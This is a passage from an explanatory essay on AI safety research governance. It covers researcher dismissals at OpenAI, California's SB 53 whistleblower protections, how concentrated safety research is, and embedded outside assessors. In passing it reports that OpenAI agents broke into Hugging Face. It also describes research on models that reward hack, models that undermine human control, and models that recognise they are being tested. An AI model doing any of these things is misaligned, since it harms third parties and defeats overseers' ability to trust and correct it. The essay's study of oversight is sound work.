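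Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information. They disagree about whether the violations happened and whether those violations were the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, but it did not describe the violations. Companies seldom discuss individual dismissals, partly for legal reasons, so the lack of detail is weak evidence against OpenAI. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details either, and nothing in writing, which is harder to explain.

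METR's role is also unclear. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the problem.

No public evidence shows that the Astra dispute caused the dismissals. The three cared about monitorability and lost their jobs soon after a public argument about it, but they had also worked closely with outsiders on a very sensitive investigation. OpenAI also listed Korbak as an author of its November study, noting that he had done the work while at the company. Unlike Philip Morris, which closed its lab and kept the results secret, OpenAI published findings that reflected badly on its own model, both at the release and after the dismissals.

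Both sides' accounts could be partly true. Suppose 200 employees have broken an information rule in some small way, and 20 of them have also annoyed their managers by criticizing the company. If the company dismisses 5 of those 20 and 5 of the other 180, all ten did break the rule, but the critics were nine times as likely to lose their jobs over it. To detect this, an outsider would need to know what happened to everyone who broke the rule, and only the company has those records. People whose job is to explain incidents to outside investigators also have more chances to break such a rule than most of their colleagues.

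Employees watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. If they can't tell what those colleagues did wrong, they may stop talking to outside groups altogether, even where the company wants them to. Speaking up as a group offers some protection. By July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. An employer would find it much harder to single out one of a thousand signatories than an employee who is an investigator's only technical contact.

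### What whistleblower law covers

Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, usually for employees who report something illegal. California, for example, protects any employee who tells a superior or a government agency about a suspected breach of the law. Federal rules also forbid agreements that stop people from reporting securities violations to the regulator, and in July 2024 some OpenAI employees complained that the company's agreements did this. The June 2024 letter called such laws insufficient because the risks it raised were often legal.

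California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees at companies that train the largest models whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These employees can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

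The law protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's superiors and to colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

| What a safety researcher does | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Shows a manager test results suggesting that a new model could help someone kill hundreds of people | Probably |
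| Tells the attorney general that the company released a model in breach of its published safety framework | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe it |
| Gives the same evidence to a newspaper or an outside evaluator | No, though other laws might |
| Tells a manager that looped models will eventually become impossible to monitor | Probably not, because the danger is not specific enough |
| Tells a manager that the lab should fund a different approach to safety | No |

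Large developers must also give these employees a way to report such dangers anonymously and keep them informed about what the company does in response. Anonymity may protect people less in research than elsewhere, because if only six people know how a model's loop works, the company has few people to suspect when someone reports a problem with it.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This is a good standard for cases like those of the 200 employees above, because a company can't win just by proving that the critic broke a rule. It would also need to show that it treats other people who break that rule the same way. But an employee who has spoken only to an outside evaluator may be unable to show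 that they made a protected report, and then the company wouldn't have to prove any of this.

Legislators have reasons to leave disagreements about research direction out of such laws. Judges would otherwise have to decide questions such as whether looped transformers were a mistake, on which OpenAI's own experts differ. If every technical objection protected the objector's job, a research director would struggle to close a failing programme, because many of the people working on it would object. Philips had this problem with a single X-ray researcher who had the owner's support.

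Even a law that protects researchers who report findings about harm does not give them the right to publish those findings. If SB 53 had applied to tobacco in 1983, DeNoble and Mele might have been able to take their results to the attorney general without losing their jobs, but Philip Morris could still have made them withdraw the paper.

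## How concentrated is AI safety research, and what could correct it from outside?

SB 53 lets some employees report a danger, but it doesn't help outsiders check a company's research. Outside checking depends on who else works on AI safety and what they can examine. Leading American universities publish more safety papers than the leading AI companies, but the companies' papers get more citations, and only the companies can freely examine their strongest models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside assessors to work inside the companies, on looser terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

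### Who writes the papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They found 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 795 came from the universities and 383, about a third, from the companies.

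The companies get more attention for each paper. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues, who divided the credit for shared papers, found that company papers across all research on generative AI averaged about 78 citations and university papers 22. Citations suggest whose methods other researchers copy, which matters if a method turns out not to work, but they are a poor guide to quality because they partly reflect fame.

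The companies also concentrated on a few approaches. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
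| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability made up 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. They expected companies to have little extra reason to study safety by design, interactions between AI systems, or models trained to misbehave. They may have been too pessimistic about the last of these, since Anthropic used such a model in its blind auditing experiment the following year.

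*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives more recent counts for the whole field. Interpretability and other attempts to understand models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of safety research, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. The 2020 figures are shaky because they probably come from only 34 papers (19 out of 34 is 55.9 percent). The number of interpretability papers may also have grown every year while their share fell. Still, doubts about interpretability's main method affect at most about a third of recent safety papers.

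### What the counts leave out

Strauss and colleagues did not count nonprofits, government institutes or any university outside their six. Including them makes the field look less concentrated. On a rough tally from public websites, organisations working on AI safety had about 620 technical researchers in 2025, only about 90 of them at Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute alone had about 50. The company figures are little better than guesses and may well be too low, but the tally also omits many academics who work on safety without calling it that.

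The result also depends on which authors are counted. *Whose fairness?* (2026) measured concentration in the neighbouring field of AI bias with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every institution contributes equally and close to 1 when one institution contributes almost everything. The coefficient was 0.59 for all authors and 0.39 for first authors only. Part of the drop occurs because the first-author figure leaves out 334 institutions that never led a paper. But Google also fell behind Carnegie Mellon and Cornell in the first-author count, which suggests that companies in that field often join projects that universities lead.

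*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that in AI as a whole, academic and industry authors typically wrote papers together at only 33 to 47 percent of the rate that random mixing would produce, even after an adjustment for missing affiliations.

Delaney and colleagues left out unpublished research and anything companies shared outside of papers. DeepMind posted its negative results on sparse autoencoders as an informal update, so the same method would have missed one of the most important interpretability results of 2025.

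### The case for doing the work inside companies

According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents, training data and the results of internal tests. Outsiders can usually send questions to a closed model and read the answers, but interpretability researchers need the numbers inside the model. To study how an unwanted behavior developed, they also need copies of the model saved during training. Running experiments on a very large model also takes engineers and expensive processors.

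Developers can also apply findings much faster when their own employees make them. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but companies had good reason to adopt it because it also made models more helpful. A university group could not have run the experiment in which Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The team could then tell colleagues directly that their safety scores looked too good.

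Some results are also risky to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

These advantages are smaller for interpretability than for most safety research. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability might be particularly well suited to universities, because researchers can improve its methods on smaller models. Much of the evidence about readable neurons came from open models, whose internals anyone can examine. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its training data and methods as well as its models. It reports that the interpretability company Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-6 Astra, and a looped model may have problems that ordinary open models lack.

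### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire seems at first like the kind of outsider the field needs, because it is a separate company, has published work that challenges a belief shared by the big labs, and has enough money to run serious experiments.

Goodfire's people and money come largely from the same circle of AI labs and their investors. In its first funding announcement, Goodfire introduced its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, as the founder of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Nick Cammarata, also on its team, had worked at OpenAI. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round that April. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a large investor in Anthropic.

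OpenAI became interested in Goodfire in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI staff were trying to understand why the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, published in September 2026, opens with the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had found that a simple detector could pick up an internal signal of reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating.

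Goodfire reportedly turned the takeover down. Then, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Goodfire's job is to monitor and debug training runs, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI says the "primary audience" will be its researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought it looked a lot like contract work.

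A rule against obvious conflicts of interest would not catch most of this. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Goodfire has no known stake in OpenAI, but Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, owns part of Goodfire, and OpenAI has considered buying it. If Goodfire's owners still hoped for a sale, they would have a reason to go easy on OpenAI, while Anthropic might gain from harsh findings. Nobody has shown that either interest affected Goodfire's research. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

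Goodfire's commercial interest in interpretability is probably more important. It gives the company an incentive to report that interpretability works on OpenAI's models, and neither a disclosure nor a cooling-off period would remove that incentive.

### Do several companies count as several tries?

Researchers often move between the labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike later made the same move. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic before leading DeepMind's interpretability team, and has trained many newcomers to the field through the MATS mentoring programme. People with the same teachers and former colleagues tend to read the same papers and learn the same tools. Nearly every group that built sparse autoencoders assumed that individual neurons mix too many concepts to interpret, so on that point the groups were pursuing variations on one approach rather than different approaches.

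Overlap also makes agreement less informative. Suppose several labs estimate how much of a model's behaviour a method can explain, and their estimates are equally accurate on average. If the errors of any two labs have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five labs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5 / 3, or about 1.7. A hundred such labs would be worth just under 2. But adding one outsider whose errors have nothing to do with theirs would raise the value of the five from 1.7 to 2.7, as long as whoever combines the estimates gives the outsider enough weight.

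Nobody has measured how correlated the labs' research bets are, but DeepMind and Anthropic responded differently to doubts about sparse autoencoders, which suggests the correlation is well below 1. The labs may amount to two or three independent attempts at interpretability, fewer than the number of companies.

The exchange of staff also has benefits. Researchers who know each other can share a negative result in a phone call, and they can move to a lab that will let them test their doubts.

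### Letting outsiders in

Outside access works because the company is no longer the only one with evidence about its own models. Anthropic was the first to promise it, in a pledge Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman promised "employee-like" access at OpenAI the same day. By mid-October, six people from METR were based at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The company cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

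OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* state the conditions unusually clearly.

| Assessor | Time | What it examines | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic has promised evaluators permanent access | The risks of Anthropic's models | Anthropic has no veto |
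| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine human control in training, tests or internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it separately |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

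OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. In return, Transluce will see the raw chains of thought of a handful of models, and it can publicly list any access requests that OpenAI refuses. Its full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this is not employee-level access.

Critics objected most to the rules on talking to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

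The list is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to hear dissent. An employee who thinks a safety method is failing would have to tell OpenAI about the conversation first, a few weeks after it dismissed three researchers who had worked closely with outsiders. Many would probably keep quiet.

OpenAI can fairly argue that giving outsiders access to its models is a risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. An organisation that knows the secrets of several rival companies will attract more capable attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles also give the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to do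 this, so the rule is reasonable if the time is limited.

There is still little evidence that access works, mainly because the OpenAI pilots have only just begun. METR has already published an assessment of how much Anthropic speeds up its own research with AI. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation. An outsider could hardly have produced this assessment from public information.

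Most of this work tests whether models are dangerous rather than whether the labs' research programmes are sound. Apollo's assignment is a partial exception, because it includes examining OpenAI's claim that people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine control. This lets an outsider check what Jakub Pachocki called the company's primary bet. No outsider has a similar assignment to judge interpretability, because Goodfire, the group that will look inside OpenAI's models, is itself an interpretability company.

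METR is working at both companies, so outside assessment could become concentrated as well. If METR has a blind spot, both companies may end up with the same one.

### Money for what the companies leave out

Public or philanthropic funders can pay for approaches that no company has a reason to support. Delaney and colleagues suggested that outside funders diversify the field by making different bets from the companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency did something like this in 2024, when it set aside £59 million for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. This approach is close to "safety by design", an area in which three leading companies had published two papers in total.

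An approach may be neglected because it is bad. Agent foundations has almost vanished from the literature, perhaps because theorists found little in it that helps with language models. But a funder can support a neglected approach without thinking it is better than interpretability. As the ceramic and polymer example showed, an approach with a lower chance of success can add more if it doesn't depend on the same assumption.

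Outside funding for AI safety research is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the field's largest philanthropic funder, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Money alone can't give outside researchers access to the internals of a closed model, but it can support quite large organisations. METR, for example, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

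Funding for the assessors is a separate problem. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

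A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid greatly affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

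Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the pool may account for only part of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developers, and rechecking an AI assessment could take months. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified assessors. A common pool would be simpler to copy, and Anthropic has said it would prefer one.

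### Agreeing on a test in advance

Access and money won't settle a disagreement if each camp can explain away the other's results. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and commit beforehand to what each side's theory predicts. The Cogitate Consortium tried this with two theories of consciousness and published its results in *Nature* in 2025.

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. Its supporters expect the essential activity to be at the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Leading supporters of both theories helped write the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They showed 256 people faces, objects,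 letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back | At the front as well | The front held the kind of picture but little about some details, such as which way a face was turned |
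| When is the activity present? | For as long as the picture is visible | In bursts when it appears and disappears | Some areas at the back tracked the duration, and the front showed no clear burst at the end |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and some between front and back |

Both theories failed on predictions that their supporters had accepted. This was useful to people who had not taken sides, but the supporters kept their theories and disputed how much the failures mattered. In 2023, a few months after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The project also took more than five years, which is too slow for AI.

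Experiments on AI models should be quicker, since researchers can copy a model exactly and repeat a test as often as they like. The dispute over neurons would be a good candidate. Supporters and sceptics could take 20 models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and count how many of the behaviours a team can identify by reading neurons within a fixed budget. If supporters expect the team to succeed with 70 percent of such models and sceptics expect 30 percent, they can agree that the side whose prediction is closer to the result wins. The wrong side would then win by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If they expected 55 and 45 percent, the wrong side would win about a quarter of the time, and they would need many more models.

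The hardest step may be finding a prediction on which the camps differ. Cammarata and his critic Jacob Hilton, for example, could expect the same result from this experiment. If so, they would find out within an afternoon of trying to write down their predictions, and that would be useful too.

### Publishing failures

When a lab publishes a failed result, others can avoid repeating it and can judge more accurately how well the method works. The best evidence for how much this matters comes from medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 antidepressant trials with the published articles about them.

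| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have concluded that 94 percent of the trials succeeded, when the true figure was 51 percent. Turner and colleagues could work this out only because the FDA had a complete list of trials. AI safety has no such list of projects, so nobody knows how many failed interpretability projects companies have left unpublished.

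Some journals accept studies before researchers collect the data. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of papers accepted in advance. Researchers may choose riskier ideas for studies they submit in advance, which would explain some of the gap. Few AI researchers would wait months for a journal's approval, but a lab could post a dated plan on its website in an hour.

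If researchers publish a failure that came from using a sound method badly, other groups may abandon the method without checking. This was less of a risk with DeepMind's result on sparse autoencoders, because the MIT researchers got similar results. Delaney and colleagues also mention more mundane obstacles to publishing. A safety result may help competitors improve their models, and researchers may not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

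A custom of openness among researchers won't give companies a reason to publish results that make a product look dangerous, but a contract may help. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions.
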